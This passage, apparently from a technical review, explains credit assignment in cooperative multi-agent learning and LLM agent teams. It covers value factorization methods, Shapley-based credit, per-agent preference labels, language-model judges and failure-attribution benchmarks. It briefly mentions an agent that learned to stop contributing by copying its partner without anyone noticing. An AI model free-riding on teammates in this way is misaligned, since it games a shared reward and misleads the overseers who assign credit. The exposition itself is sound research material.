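When the partner chooses at random, A averages (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.3 and each safe action averages −4. The overall average is −4.4. An additive fit predicts each pair's score by adding the two actions' averages and subtracting the overall average. It therefore ranks the best pair last, at −6.2, below a mismatch at −4.9 and a safe pair at −3.6.

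An agent can learn to avoid an action that would have been excellent with the right partner, which researchers call relative overgeneralization. *Greedy based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains that this usually happens when agents learn independently and one is punished for another's failure to coordinate. Value factorization is meant to help by assigning credit, but a model that can't represent the scores can assign it badly and produce the same result.

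Son and colleagues trained several methods on this game for 20,000 steps. The agents acted entirely at random, so a lack of exploration couldn't explain a failure. The additive method, VDN, learned a value of −5.42 for the best pair and preferred a safe one. QMIX learned about −8.08 for all five pairs that include A and about 0 for the four safe pairs, so it also chose a safe pair. The average payoff of the five pairs that include A, one 8 and four −12s, is −8.

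### Why the result depends on the penalty and the data

Rashid and colleagues use the same game to argue that QMIX would fail even with perfect training. They present a monotonic fit that values the best pair at −12 as the one with the smallest error, but its total squared error is 400, while the fit QMIX learned has an error of about 320. A monotonic fit that values the best pair at 8 and every other pair at −6 has an error of only 288. The best monotonic fit would therefore value the best pair highest, so QMIX fails in this game because its training settled on a worse fit.

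Their general point is still right, because a larger penalty makes even the best fit choose wrongly. The following results assume that all nine pairs are equally common and that the fit has the smallest possible squared error:

| Penalty for a mismatch | Choice of the additive fit | Choice of the monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 8 | Best pair | Best pair |
| Between 8 and about 13.8 | Safe pair | Best pair |
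| More than about 13.8 | Safe pair | Safe pair |

The result also depends on how often each action appears in the data. If the partner chooses A with probability q, A averages 8q − 12(1 − q) and a safe action averages −12q, so A has the higher average only when q is above 37.5%. Agents that act at random 10% of the time choose A in about 93% of runs if they already prefer it, but in only about 3% if they prefer a safe action, so an additive model will keep recommending the action they already prefer. More exploration can't switch the recommendation from the safe action to A, because even a partner that always acts at random chooses A only a third of the time.

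Wan and colleagues found this dependence on the starting point during training. In one of their games, when agents acted at random 40% of the time, about 35% of training runs ended at the best pair and 65% at a worse one. When agents acted at random more than about 86% of the time, only one stable outcome remained, which they point out is not necessarily the best one.

An overseer who looks only at the finished team may not notice any of this. The agents work together reliably, their scores are steady, and each agent's utilities correctly show that it would do worse if it alone switched to A.

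Having agents work in sequence can remove the problem. If the writer reads the plan before choosing how to write, its utilities can depend on the plan, so it can answer A with A and B with B. If training treats planning and writing as separate steps, the value of each plan is based on the best response to it, and A is clearly the better plan. Monotonic models have difficulty mainly with agents that must choose without seeing one another's choices, such as parallel solvers. But reading the plan doesn't settle how to divide the credit, because the 8 points still require both agents.

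### How general the failure is

Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *MAVEN*, call tables with reversals nonmonotonic. They trained QMIX on this example, with all nine pairs equally common:

| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: A | 10.4 | 0 | 10 |
| First agent: B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| First agent: C | 10 | 10 | 10 |

QMIX learned a value of 6.08 for the best pair and 11.87 for the pair in which both agents choose C, so it chose a pair worth 10 over one worth 10.4. That costs little, but Mahajan and colleagues offer a theorem according to which the loss can be much larger. It covers any number of agents with at least three actions each, and assumes that every joint action is equally common and that the monotonic fit minimises squared error exactly. Let the best joint action be worth R + δ, with b joint actions worth 0 and the other a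 worth R. According to the theorem, QMIX chooses wrongly whenever

δ ≤ R · [√(a(b + 1)/(a + b)) − 1].

For two agents with three actions each, a is 6 and b is 2, so the limit on δ is half of R. If most pairs are worth 10, QMIX would miss a best pair worth up to 15.

The proof compares only two forms of monotonic fit, and another form has a lower squared error. When the best pair is worth 15, both fits in the proof have a squared error of 150. A fit that assigns 11.25 to the best pair and to three of the pairs worth 10 has an error of about 85. This makes the exact formula doubtful, but the conclusion still holds in this example because the better fit also gives the agents no reason to prefer the best pair.

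A second theorem in the same paper covers agents that mostly follow their preferred actions and explore less over time. From it, Mahajan and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed number of runs, exploring more can make QMIX less likely to learn the best action. They propose giving all the agents a shared random signal at the start of each run and training them to behave differently for different signals. The agents can then try an unusual combination of actions together instead of relying on separate random choices to produce it. In a game with ten steps, this method's median score was 13, the best possible, while QMIX stayed at 10.

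Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *ConcaveQ*, give a more sweeping result. Suppose each of n agents can face |S| situations and has |A| actions, and the best joint action varies uniformly at random from one combination of situations to the next. If n is at least log(2|A| · log₂|A|) + 1, where the first logarithm is to base |S|, a monotonic model finds the best joint action in an average share of combinations no greater than

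((e + 1)/|A|) · δⁿ⁻¹,

where e is about 2.718 and δ is now some constant between 0 and 1. With ten situations and 20 actions per agent, the theorem applies to teams of four or more, and the share is below 19%.

The theorem's result comes mostly from assuming that each agent's utility depends only on its own situation, while its best action depends at random on every agent's situation. An agent that doesn't know the others' situations will usually choose wrongly however the utilities are combined, so the theorem is as much about missing information as about monotonic mixing. Real tasks are also more regular than the theorem assumes. For example, a careful draft is probably better than a careless one in most situations.

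The restriction hurt performance in some experiments but not in others. Son and colleagues used a hunting game in which the team earns 1 point when at least two predators catch the prey together and loses points when one catches it alone. With a penalty of 0.5, VDN and QMIX learned to hunt, though more slowly than QTRAN. With four predators and a penalty of 1 or 1.5, predators trained with VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. In the StarCraft battles often used as tests, Wan and colleagues found that methods able to represent any table did no better than QMIX. They suggest that the rewards in those battles are already close enough to monotonic.

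### What richer factorizations do

Three well-known methods let the agents keep separate utilities without requiring the team's value to be a monotonic function of them.

QTRAN trains one network to predict the score of every joint action, with no restriction on its form. It also trains a utility for each agent. If every agent sees the whole situation, the utilities have to satisfy

Q₁(u₁) + … + Qₙ(uₙ) − Q_joint(u) = 0 for the agents' preferred joint action,

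and the left side must be at least 0 for every other joint action. In other words, the sum of the utilities has to be exactly right for the preferred joint action and may be too high anywhere else. This is enough to make the preferred joint action the best one. Any other joint action scores no more than the sum of its utilities, and that sum is no more than the preferred actions' sum, which equals their actual score. When agents see only part of the situation, QTRAN adds a correction term.

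*QPLEX* (2020) starts from the team's value when every agent takes its preferred action. If any agent takes a different action, it subtracts an amount that can depend on the whole joint action. On the game with scores of 8, −12 and 0, both QPLEX and QTRAN reproduced all nine scores to within about 0.2.

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixing network but changes which errors count most. In one version, the best joint action has a weight of 1 and every other has a smaller weight, α. In another, joint actions whose value the model underestimates have the full weight. If the penalty in the game is 20, an ordinary monotonic fit chooses a safe pair, but halving the weight of every pair except the best one corrects the choice. Finding the best joint action requires a second, unrestricted network like QTRAN's. In Rashid and colleagues' experiments, neither the weights nor the second network alone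 solved a hunting game with eight agents.

They prove that some positive α always leads to the right choice. The value that their proof guarantees shrinks as the number of joint actions grows. For a single decision, it has to be below

(gap between the best score and the next)² / [(range of scores)² × (number of joint actions)].

In the game with a penalty of 12, this is 8²/(20² × 9), or about 0.018. With three agents, 20 actions each, and the same gap and range, α would have to be about 0.00002. A larger α may work, but the guarantee doesn't cover the values used in the experiments, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.75.

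### What the extra freedom costs

Being able to represent a table does not guarantee that a method will learn it. QTRAN's conditions apply to every joint action in every situation. These are far too many to enforce exactly, so the method uses training penalties to push the networks towards meeting them. In the game with four predators and the largest penalty, its basic version never reached a positive score, though a stricter version was still improving when training ended. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that newer methods often outperform QTRAN. According to the paper, the proofs show that QTRAN's agents jointly choose the action the model rates best, but not, as is commonly thought, that QTRAN can represent every table for which separate choices could produce the best joint action.

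QPLEX failed the hunting game with eight agents even though it can represent the scores. Weighted QMIX solved the game faster than QTRAN when the penalty for hunting alone was 2, but Wan and colleagues found that the usual weight of 0.1 was too large for bigger penalties. On one difficult StarCraft map, Weighted QMIX did worse than ordinary QMIX. Changing the design of Weighted QMIX's second network improved the result considerably, so the problem was at least partly that the network was difficult to train.

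Wan and colleagues also tested the richer methods on three single-decision games. The games had 9 joint actions (two agents with three actions each), 216 (three agents with six each) and 20,736 (four agents with twelve each). In the two larger games, the prediction errors of QTRAN, QPLEX and Weighted QMIX did not fall during training. Their own method found the best joint action in all three games. It replaces the scores of joint actions worse than the current choice with a single lower target, so the model doesn't have to learn those scores accurately.

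An overseer who spent five minutes on each verdict would need about 1,700 hours to judge all 20,736 joint actions once. A developer who relies on human verdicts should therefore keep the number of choices small and use a richer factorization only when there is evidence that a monotonic one fails.

### Whether the new utilities measure credit

QTRAN's results on the nine-pair game include the utilities it learned:

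| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's utility | 3.84 | −2.06 | −2.25 |
| Second agent's utility | 4.16 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Both agents correctly prefer A, but the first agent's utility is 5.90 higher for A than for B, while the second's is only 1.87 higher. The two agents have identical roles in the game, so this difference can't reflect their contributions. The sum of the utilities also predicts the score poorly when the agents don't match. If the first agent chooses A and the second chooses B, the utilities add up to 6.1, but the score is −12.

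QPLEX's utilities contain even less information about credit. The amount it subtracts can depend on the whole joint action, so very different utilities can fit the same scores as long as each agent's best action keeps the highest utility. Weighted QMIX is designed to allow larger errors in the scores of joint actions with low weights, but those scores are needed to work out what an agent's choice contributed.

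The unrestricted network in QTRAN or Weighted QMIX is a better source of credit than the utilities. It predicts the score of each joint action, so a developer can use it to calculate marginal contributions. In the example, moving both agents from B to A raises the score from 0 to 8. The first move lowers the score by 12 and the second raises it by 20. Averaged over both orders, each agent's Shapley share is 4, which fits the symmetry of the game. But the shares don't show the loss of 12, which a developer would most need to know about before changing only one agent. Their accuracy also depends on the network's predictions for combinations that the agents may seldom have tried.

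### Testing for interaction

Before fitting any of these models, a developer can check whether the agents interact. For two agents, the test compares four scores:

I = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none).

If agents A and B contribute independently, I is zero. For the planner (A) and the writer (B), I is 70 − 10 − 40 + 0 = 20, the number of points gained only when both take part.

Other agents can change the answer, which is why Ben-Gal and Tong's condition for additivity has to hold for every pair and every group of others. With the checker (C) in every team, the planner and the writer have an interaction of 90 − 10 − 50 + 0 = 30. The three agents have six such values:

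| Pair | Without the third agent | With the third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and writer | 20 | 30 |
| Writer and checker | 10 | 20 |
| Planner and checker | 0 | 10 |

Testing the planner and checker by themselves would miss their interaction, because there is no text to check until the writer joins. It therefore makes sense to test them in the team that will be used, by comparing the full team with versions that lack the planner, the checker or both. Ruling out all interaction in a ten-agent team would mean checking 1,013 independent conditions, so a developer has to choose which pairs matter enough to test.

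Testing for the interaction takes more verdicts than comparing two teams. Suppose the overseer only passes or fails each report, and each team passes about half the time. With m verdicts per team, the variance of each pass rate is 0.25/m. The interaction combines four pass rates, so its standard error is √(4 × 0.25/m) = 1/√m. Reducing that to 0.05 takes 400 verdicts per team, or 1,600 in total. Estimating the difference between two teams with the same standard error takes only 200 verdicts per team, or 400 in total.

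At five minutes per verdict, that takes about 133 hours instead of 33. Even then, the test would detect an interaction of 14 percentage points only about 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance threshold. A result close to zero may therefore mean only that the overseer judged too few reports.

Marks out of 100 can be much more efficient. If they have a standard deviation of 15, then 25 marks on each of the four teams give the interaction a standard error of 6 points. The planner and writer's 20-point interaction would therefore be clear after 100 verdicts. With either kind of verdict, the result applies only to the scale used, because changing the scale can create or remove an interaction.

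An interaction shows that an additive model is wrong, but a monotonic one may still fit. To test the monotonic model, the developer has to look for a reversal. For example, the detailed plan was 20 points better than a loose one when the writer followed it, but 15 points worse when the writer improvised. Both differences have to be clearly different from zero, because noise can easily give a small effect the wrong sign.

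Not every reversal will mislead the agents. The best monotonic fit to those four scores keeps the correct 90 and 70 for the writer who follows plans, and predicts 57.5 for both plans with the writer who improvises. The detailed plan paired with the writer who follows it still scores highest. The developer would be misled only when choosing a plan for the writer who improvises.

### Predicting teams that the model has not seen

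A second test is to check a credit model's predictions about new teams. The developer fits the model to some teams, predicts another team's score and asks the overseer to judge that team. The additive model fitted to pairs would clearly fail this test, since it predicted 65 for the trio, which scored 90. With 25 marks on each of the four teams and the same standard deviation of 15, the 25-point error is about six times its standard error.

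A developer can expose a reversal with a single prediction by holding back the right team. Suppose the developer knows three of the four scores for the two-part report, which are 100 when both halves are for experts and 0 for each mismatch. From these scores, writing for experts seems the better choice for each agent. The overseer also gives 100 to a report with both halves for beginners, but a monotonic model must predict no more than 0 for it, and an additive model predicts −100.

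A monotonic model doesn't always make a prediction that can fail. If the empty team and each of two agents alone score 0, the model allows any score of 0 or more for the pair. The developer should check whether the model allows a wide range of scores before treating a good fit as evidence.

An additive model can also predict correctly because interactions cancel out. When it uses the scores of three pairs to predict the trio's score, its error is half the sum of the pair interactions plus any effect that requires all three agents. Suppose the planner and writer gain 20 points by working together, the writer and checker lose 20, and there are no other interactions. The prediction for the trio would be exactly right, but some predictions for single agents would be wrong, so it helps to test teams of several sizes.

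A developer who wants to replace the writer should test the planner with a different writer, and one who wants to drop the checker should test a team without it. Testing on teams drawn at random from past runs is less informative, because most will resemble teams the model has already seen, and errors about particular pairs, like those among Bonhomme's economists, would barely show.

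## What to do when individual credit cannot be recovered

When agents interact strongly, a developer has two options. The first is to assign part of the credit to groups of agents without dividing it within each group. This works with ordinary joint verdicts, but it doesn't show which agents in a group earned the credit. The second is to collect evidence about individual agents, which requires someone to judge more than the final result.

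### Credit for groups

The Shapley calculation split the 90 points that the planner (A), the writer (B) and the checker (C) earned together into five parts: 10 from the planner alone, 40 from the writer alone, 20 that need the planner and the writer, 10 that need the writer and the checker, and 10 that need all three. It divided each joint part equally among the agents involved, so the agents' shares of those 40 points come from a fairness rule, not from anything the overseer observed.

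Reporting the parts themselves avoids this. It also distinguishes the three two-agent games that have the same Shapley values. If both agents are needed, the only part is 100 points for the pair. If either suffices, the parts are 100 for each agent and −100 for the pair. If each adds 50, the parts are 50 for each agent and none for the pair.

Game theorists call these parts Harsanyi dividends. The part belonging to a group T is

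m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · v(R), summed over every team R inside T, including T itself and the empty team.

For the group of all three agents, this gives 90 − 70 − 10 − 50 + 10 + 40 + 0 − 0 = 10. This result includes the noise from all eight team values. If each value is an average of 25 marks with a standard deviation of 15, the standard error is about 8.5 points, almost as large as the part itself.

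A coarser summary is often enough. The Shapley interaction index takes the interaction between two agents, which depends on who else is present, and averages it:

I(i, j) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)],

summed over every team S without i and j. With three agents, both weights are 1/2. The planner and the writer have an interaction of 20 without the checker and 30 with it, so their index is 25. The index is 15 for the writer and the checker, and 5 for the planner and the checker.

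These numbers describe how strongly pairs interact, but they are not shares of the score. The values of a related measure, the Shapley–Taylor index, add up to 90. When limited to pairs, the index credits each agent with the score it achieves alone and divides any part of the score that requires three or more agents equally among the pairs in that group.

| | Planner | Writer | Checker | Planner and writer | Writer and checker | Planner and checker |
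|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 23.3 | 58.3 | 8.3 | | | |
| Shapley–Taylor index for pairs | 10 | 40 | 0 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 3.3 |

Estimating such numbers for a large team usually requires a model that includes interactions between pairs of agents but not among larger groups. In the example, a pair model fitted by least squares to all eight teams misses each score by only 1.25 points, and its pair terms are 25, 15 and 5, the same as the interaction indices.

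Pair models do much worse when several agents duplicate one another. Suppose any one of four agents can find the fact that earns 100 points. Each agent scores 100 alone and each pair also scores 100, so every pair has an interaction of −100. A model fitted to those teams predicts 400 − 600 = −200 for all four agents together, but the true score is 100. A developer who uses a pair model should therefore include some verdicts on larger teams.

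### When to treat agents as a unit

A developer can also merge agents before calculating credit. If the planner and the writer count as one agent, only four teams remain. The merged pair scores 70, the checker 0, and all three together 90, so the pair's Shapley share is 80 and the checker's is 10. The checker's share was 8.3 before the merger. It rises because the 10 points that require all three agents are now split two ways instead of three. How the developer groups agents can therefore change the credit of agents outside the group.

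One sensible way to choose the groups is to minimize the joint points between them. Merging the planner and the writer leaves 20 points that need both the pair and the checker. Merging the writer and the checker would leave 30, and merging the planner and the checker would leave 40.

The case for replacing two agents together is much stronger when their choices have to match than when they only complement each other. If two agents each write half of a report for experts, and one is replaced by an agent that writes for beginners, the score falls from 100 to 0. If both are replaced by agents that write for beginners, it stays at 100. Testing the new agents one at a time would therefore reject both, even though they work just as well together as the old ones. Complementarity alone is a weak reason for a joint replacement. The planner and the writer gain 20 points from working together, but a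 developer can still try a new planner with the old writer and see whether the score rises.

Agents can also be trained as a unit, by letting them try new behaviour together and giving both the same reward. This can help in the game where an ambitious approach yields a reward of 8 only if both agents adopt it, because when both play safe, neither can do better by changing alone. However, each agent's reward again includes its partner's luck, and one agent can stop contributing without anyone noticing, as the reasoning agent did when it learned to copy its partner. If the agents always appear together, the overseer has to train them as a unit, because joint verdicts can't separate their contributions.

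### Labels for individual agents

The most direct way to get evidence about individual agents is to ask evaluators to judge each one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated five unmanned boats protecting an island from five attackers. After each run, an evaluator labeled every boat good or poor. A reward model then learned to score the boats from these labels using the Bradley-Terry model, with each good boat treated as preferred to each poor boat in the same run. A run in which every boat got the same label provided no comparisons.

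The evaluator applied one of three criteria: staying inside a circle, not crossing another boat's path dangerously, or taking one attacker per boat. The table compares reward models trained on labels for individual boats with models trained on labels for the whole team. It also gives the results of training the boats with the individual labels.

| Criterion | Reward model's accuracy, team labels | Accuracy, individual labels | Criterion satisfied, before and after training | Island defended, before and after |
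|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 99.9% | 99.9% | 67.7%, 72.4% | 85.3%, 84.7% |
| Crossing | 80.6% | 99.3% | 38.6%, 45.0% | 85.3%, 89.5% |
| One attacker each | 84.0% | 94.7% | 51.6%, 59.9% | 85.3%, 88.7% |

Individual labels helped with the two criteria that depend on how boats behave towards others, but not with the circle criterion, which can be judged from one boat's position. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the models' accuracy fell only to 95.0% for crossing and 91.0% for attackers.

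However, no people took part. A script that ChatGPT wrote both supplied the labels and measured the improvement. Kim and colleagues also didn't train any boats on team labels, so the better reward models are the only direct evidence that individual labels are worth the extra work.

Their method adds a weighted reward from the individual labels to the original team reward, so the labels don't have to agree with the team's success. The labels for the circle correlated slightly negatively with the original reward (−0.22), while the other two sets correlated positively (0.31 and 0.20). A small weight improved the boats' compliance while barely weakening their defense of the island, but with a weight of 25 or more they stopped defending it altogether.

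### Comparing an agent with itself

Ranking the members of one run makes more sense for five identical boats than for agents with different jobs, such as planning and checking. For such agents, an evaluator can instead compare the same agent in two runs.

A joint preference can't replace this comparison because the better of two runs may contain an agent that did worse, as Kou, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*. If an overseer prefers a report for its writing despite its weaker plan, training on that preference alone will teach the planner the weaker plan. Kou and colleagues therefore add a label for each agent that records in which run it did better, so that training can also use what agents did well in the losing run.

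Kou and colleagues' method keeps the number of labels manageable. An earlier method, introduced in *DPM* (Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024), has a language model compare the agents' contributions with one another. By Kou and colleagues' count, it needs a label for every pair of agents at every step of both runs. For three agents and runs of 20 steps, that comes to 120 labels, while Kou and colleagues' method needs three. In StarCraft battles, their method substantially improved results on data where joint and individual preferences disagreed.

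*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) drops the joint preference and gives each agent its own teacher. The teacher compares two stretches of behaviour and picks the one in which its agent contributed more. In the idealised version, an agent tries a different policy while the others keep theirs, and it keeps the new policy if its teacher approves. The process stops when no teacher approves of any change.

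Mu and colleagues prove that the agents then reach a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that a teacher prefers an agent's new policy exactly when the policy raises the team's expected score. This is a strong assumption because such a teacher must already know the direction of the agent's effect on the score, which is much of what credit assignment is meant to determine. For example, a planner's teacher would have to approve of detailed plans if the writer follows them and reject them if the writer improvises, so the teacher would need to know how the writer uses plans as well as what the plan contains.

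An equilibrium also isn't necessarily good. In the game with the ambitious approach, both teachers would correctly reject a switch by one agent, so the team would stay with a safe pair worth 0 instead of 8.

The practical version learns a reward model from each teacher's preferences, adds up the models' predictions and trains the agents on the total with QMIX. It also assumes that when one agent does better by its own teacher's standard, the others together lose less than it gains. A penalty during training makes the reward models less likely to violate this assumption. On three small navigation and communication tasks and a simulated phone factory, the agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, though slightly worse when three of them had to spread out over three landmarks. In these tests, simple rules written for each role stood in for human teachers. Each round of feedback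 used 300 comparisons per agent, which would take people 15 hours for three agents at one minute per comparison.

### A language model as the judge

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, used language models as the judges. For each agent in turn, the language model compares descriptions of the situation before and after a move, with that agent marked as "ego" and the others as teammates, and judges whether the move helped the team. A scoring model learns from these rankings, and the agent's reward is the rise in its score from one situation to the next. Inconsistent rankings of the same pair of situations shrink this reward towards zero, so they do less damage.

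The prompt instructs the model to assume teammates will do what is best for the team. Without that instruction, two agents who need to press two switches might each keep changing direction in response to the other. The instruction also stops an agent from learning to make up for a lazy partner.

In three small simulated tasks, agents with these rewards learned good policies faster than agents trained with VDN, QMIX or the team's reward. VDN and QMIX began learning much faster only after a few hundred thousand further steps. Asking about each pair four times also helped when simulated rankings were right 80% of the time, raising performance on the switches task to the best possible level.

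Assuming ideal teammates is useful for training but can distort credit. A judge who imagines the best possible writer will prefer a detailed plan to a loose one, even if the team's actual writer improvises and would do better with the loose plan.

| Study | What the judge compares | How individual and team judgments relate |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Agents within one run | They may conflict, and a weight sets the balance |
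| Kou and colleagues | The same agent in two runs | They may conflict, and training uses both |
| Mu and colleagues | The same agent in two runs | An agent's teacher prefers a change exactly when it raises the team's score |
| Lin and colleagues | The situation before and after an agent's move | A move is good if it helps a team whose other members act ideally |

### How people judge members of a group

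Human overseers may judge something different from what a rule or a script computes. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (2013), David Lagnado, Tobias Gerstenberg and Ro'i Zultan found that how much responsibility people assign to a member for a group's result depends on how important the member seemed before anyone acted and how close the member came to making the difference between success and failure.

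A member's responsibility measures how close it came to being decisive. It equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the member decisive. If either of two agents can find a fact and both do, each would have been decisive had the other failed. N is therefore 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2, although leave-one-out gives both of them 0. If the task needs both agents and they succeed, each is already decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1. The responsibilities add up to 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total. The importance a member seemed to have in advance is even further from marginal contribution, because it doesn't depend on what the member did. A writer agent could get credit for having the main job even in a run where the planner's work determined the outcome.

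People also consider effort when they assign credit. In *Actual and Counterfactual Effort Contribute to Responsibility Attributions in Collaborative Tasks*, Yang Xiang and colleagues (2023) asked participants to judge the responsibility of people working together to lift a box. The model that best matched these judgments combined how hard each person tried with how a different effort would have changed the outcome. The force each person applied mattered less. Marginal contribution ignores effort, so it could give a strong person who easily does most of the lifting more credit than people would.

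An overseer reading a log could make a similar mistake if a long chain of work looked like effort. Asking whether the report would have been worse with an ordinary plan is probably safer than asking how responsible the planner was.

### Credit from a transcript

Jiang and colleagues call the credit they trace through the log of a single run the Semantic Shapley Value. It requires a rubric, a list of things the result should contain with points for each, and a language model that goes through the log:

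1. Find the rubric items that the final result satisfies.
2. Trace the content behind each item back through the messages it came from.
3. List the sets of agents whose contributions would have been enough to produce it.
4. Discard any set that contains a smaller sufficient set.
5. Divide the item's points among the agents by the Shapley rule.

Suppose a report earns 20 points for a key statistic. The planner found it and the writer included it, so each gets 10. If the checker also passed the writer a reworded version, but the writer already had the statistic from the planner, step 4 discards the longer route through the checker, who gets nothing. If the checker had instead found the statistic independently, the report would have needed the writer and either the planner or the checker. The writer would then get 13.3 points and the other two 3.3 each.

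Jiang and colleagues compared this credit with ordinary Shapley values, which they calculated by scoring every smaller team, for 50 medical questions that a team of three agents answered. The Kendall rank correlation with the Shapley values, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.814 for this credit, 0.575 for leave-one-out and 0.479 for a language model that judged the contributions directly. Reading the log took about 14 model calls per question, compared with 96 for the full Shapley calculation.

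This test was close to the easiest possible. The two kinds of credit are provably the same if a team's value depends only on its members, the log shows everything relevant, and no message hides another or depends on the order of work. The team met these conditions by design, because its agents worked on separate parts of the question and a final step combined their answers without interaction. Leave-one-out would also have matched the Shapley values if the team had been perfectly additive, so its poor result suggests noise in the grading or overlap between the agents. There was probably some overlap, since one common error was to miss that two agents had each satisfied the same rubric item.

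Another common error was reversing the sign of items that deduct points. This could hurt a checker in particular, because deleting a false claim leaves no content in the report to trace back to the checker.

In tests that disturbed individual agents in four more complicated workflows, the average rank correlation between an agent's credit and the drop in score was 0.87 for moderate and severe damage, 0.81 for removal and 0.61 for slight damage. So the credit is a fair guide to which agents matter, but it describes only the run that took place. Without the planner, the writer might still have found the statistic, and nobody could learn that from a log of the full team.

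### When the team fails

A transcript is also useful when there is no credit to divide. Yang and colleagues point out that if a team scores 0, the Shapley shares must add up to 0 and reveal little about what went wrong. Suppose a faulty checker deletes the report, so the full team scores 0 while the smaller teams score as before. The shares are then about −7 for the planner, 28 for the writer and −22 for the checker. The checker gets the lowest share, but the planner also gets a negative share despite producing a good plan. If every smaller team also scores 0, every share is 0.

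One proposal is to look for the first harmful message instead. A judge reads the run up to its midpoint and decides whether it is still on track. If it is, the search continues in the later half, and otherwise in the earlier half. The remaining messages are halved again in the same way, so a run of 100 messages takes about seven judgments. The developer then trains the agent responsible to prefer a better message at that point, and gives credit to agents that later tried to repair the damage.

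But this search can blame the wrong message when a later message repairs an error. Suppose the second of eight messages contains an error, the fifth repairs it and the seventh introduces another. The judge checks the run after four messages, finds it off track, searches only the earlier half and blames the second message, although the seventh caused the failure. Checking the run after every message would reveal the repair but require more judgments. The proposal is theoretical, and Yang and colleagues leave experiments to later work.

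### How accurate automatic blame is

Who&When, the collection of 184 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues labelled by hand, is a standard test of whether a program can find the source of a failure. It contains 126 runs by teams that an algorithm assembled and 58 by a carefully built team called Magentic-One. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method found the step that caused the failure without being given the correct answer to the task.

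| Method | Assembled by an algorithm | Built by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Best original method (2025) | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| Best prompted method, same model as SOAP (2026) | 39.7% | 21.8% |
| SOAP (2026) | 47.6% | 34.5% |

The last two rows come from Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*. They developed SOAP because the worst-looking step is often not the one that caused the trouble. For example, an agent may click on the wrong link and then spend ten steps on visibly failing attempts to recover. SOAP runs the log through an open language model and scores each step by how far the model's internal representation of it departs from the usual patterns in other failed runs. It then uses the model's attention, which indicates which earlier text each step drew on, to pass each step's score back to earlier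 steps.

The improvement since 2025 is large, but the numbers are imprecise. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues set aside half of the failures for testing, so one case among the hand-built team's failures changes the accuracy by more than three percentage points. On the two parts of TraceElephant, a different collection, SOAP found the right step in 35.7% and 23.2% of cases, and *ReCast* reports 35.7% and 27.0%.

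Finding the agent responsible for a failure is easier than finding the step. The best combination of methods in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) named the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%. But as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, a method that picks the wrong step still counts as right about the agent if the same agent also took the step that caused the failure. Some of the correct agent answers therefore point to the wrong step, which is of little help to a developer who wants to fix the agent.

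Labels can also make a method look better than it is. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied single agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. A rule that always blames the last step, without reading the run, matched the label 67 to 96% of the time. Most of these agents failed by giving up, and by convention the label marks the step where they gave up, which is near the end. Replaying the runs confirmed a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule was barely better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. Several published methods still have a clear advantage on other datasets when measured this way.

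Many failures may not have a single culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore combines the views of several annotators and allows more than one step in a run to count as leading to failure. This suits teams of interacting agents, where correcting either of two mistakes might have prevented the failure.

Even inaccurate methods can be useful over many runs. Zhang and colleagues' three original methods were frequently wrong about individual failures of Magentic-One, but all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. A developer deciding which agent to improve first needs only that overall result. It is less reliable if the judge tends to blame the most active agent, which may not be the one that makes the most mistakes.

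## Checking the credit and training agents on it

A developer who has estimated each agent's credit can check whether the estimates are accurate and whether training on them improves the team. The two questions are separate because agents can learn well from credit that badly misstates their contributions, and accurate credit can be a worse reward than the team's overall score.

### Planting an agent of known worth

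Nobody knows the true contribution of a real planner, but a developer can add an agent with a known effect and see what credit it gets. An idle agent passes on whatever it receives. A second writer does exactly the same job as the first, so the report gets no better. A saboteur adds errors that lower the score of any report by 12 points. If the developer adds one of these to the planner (A), the writer (B) and the checker (C), a correct calculation gives:

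| Planted agent | Its leave-one-out contribution | Its Shapley value | Shapley values of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle agent | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Second writer | 0 | 25.8 | First writer 25.8, planner 27.5, checker 10.8 |
| Saboteur | −12 | −6 | Writer falls from 58.3 to 52.3 |

The correct credit depends on how contribution is defined, so the developer has to calculate it before the test. Two identical writers must get equal credit, but each gets less than half of the 58.3 that a single writer gets. The saboteur's Shapley value is only half of the damage, because the saboteur can do damage only when there is a report to spoil, so the writer shares the loss.

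Some methods fail these tests. If all the data come from the full team, the data-dependent Shapley value gives the idle agent 22.5 of the 90 points. QTRAN's utilities fail the test with copies because they give two interchangeable agents very different values for the same switch.

Adding a saboteur also tests the overseer. If careful graders take off 12 points for the planted errors and the overseer takes off 6, the problem is in the overseer's verdicts, and no credit method can fix it.

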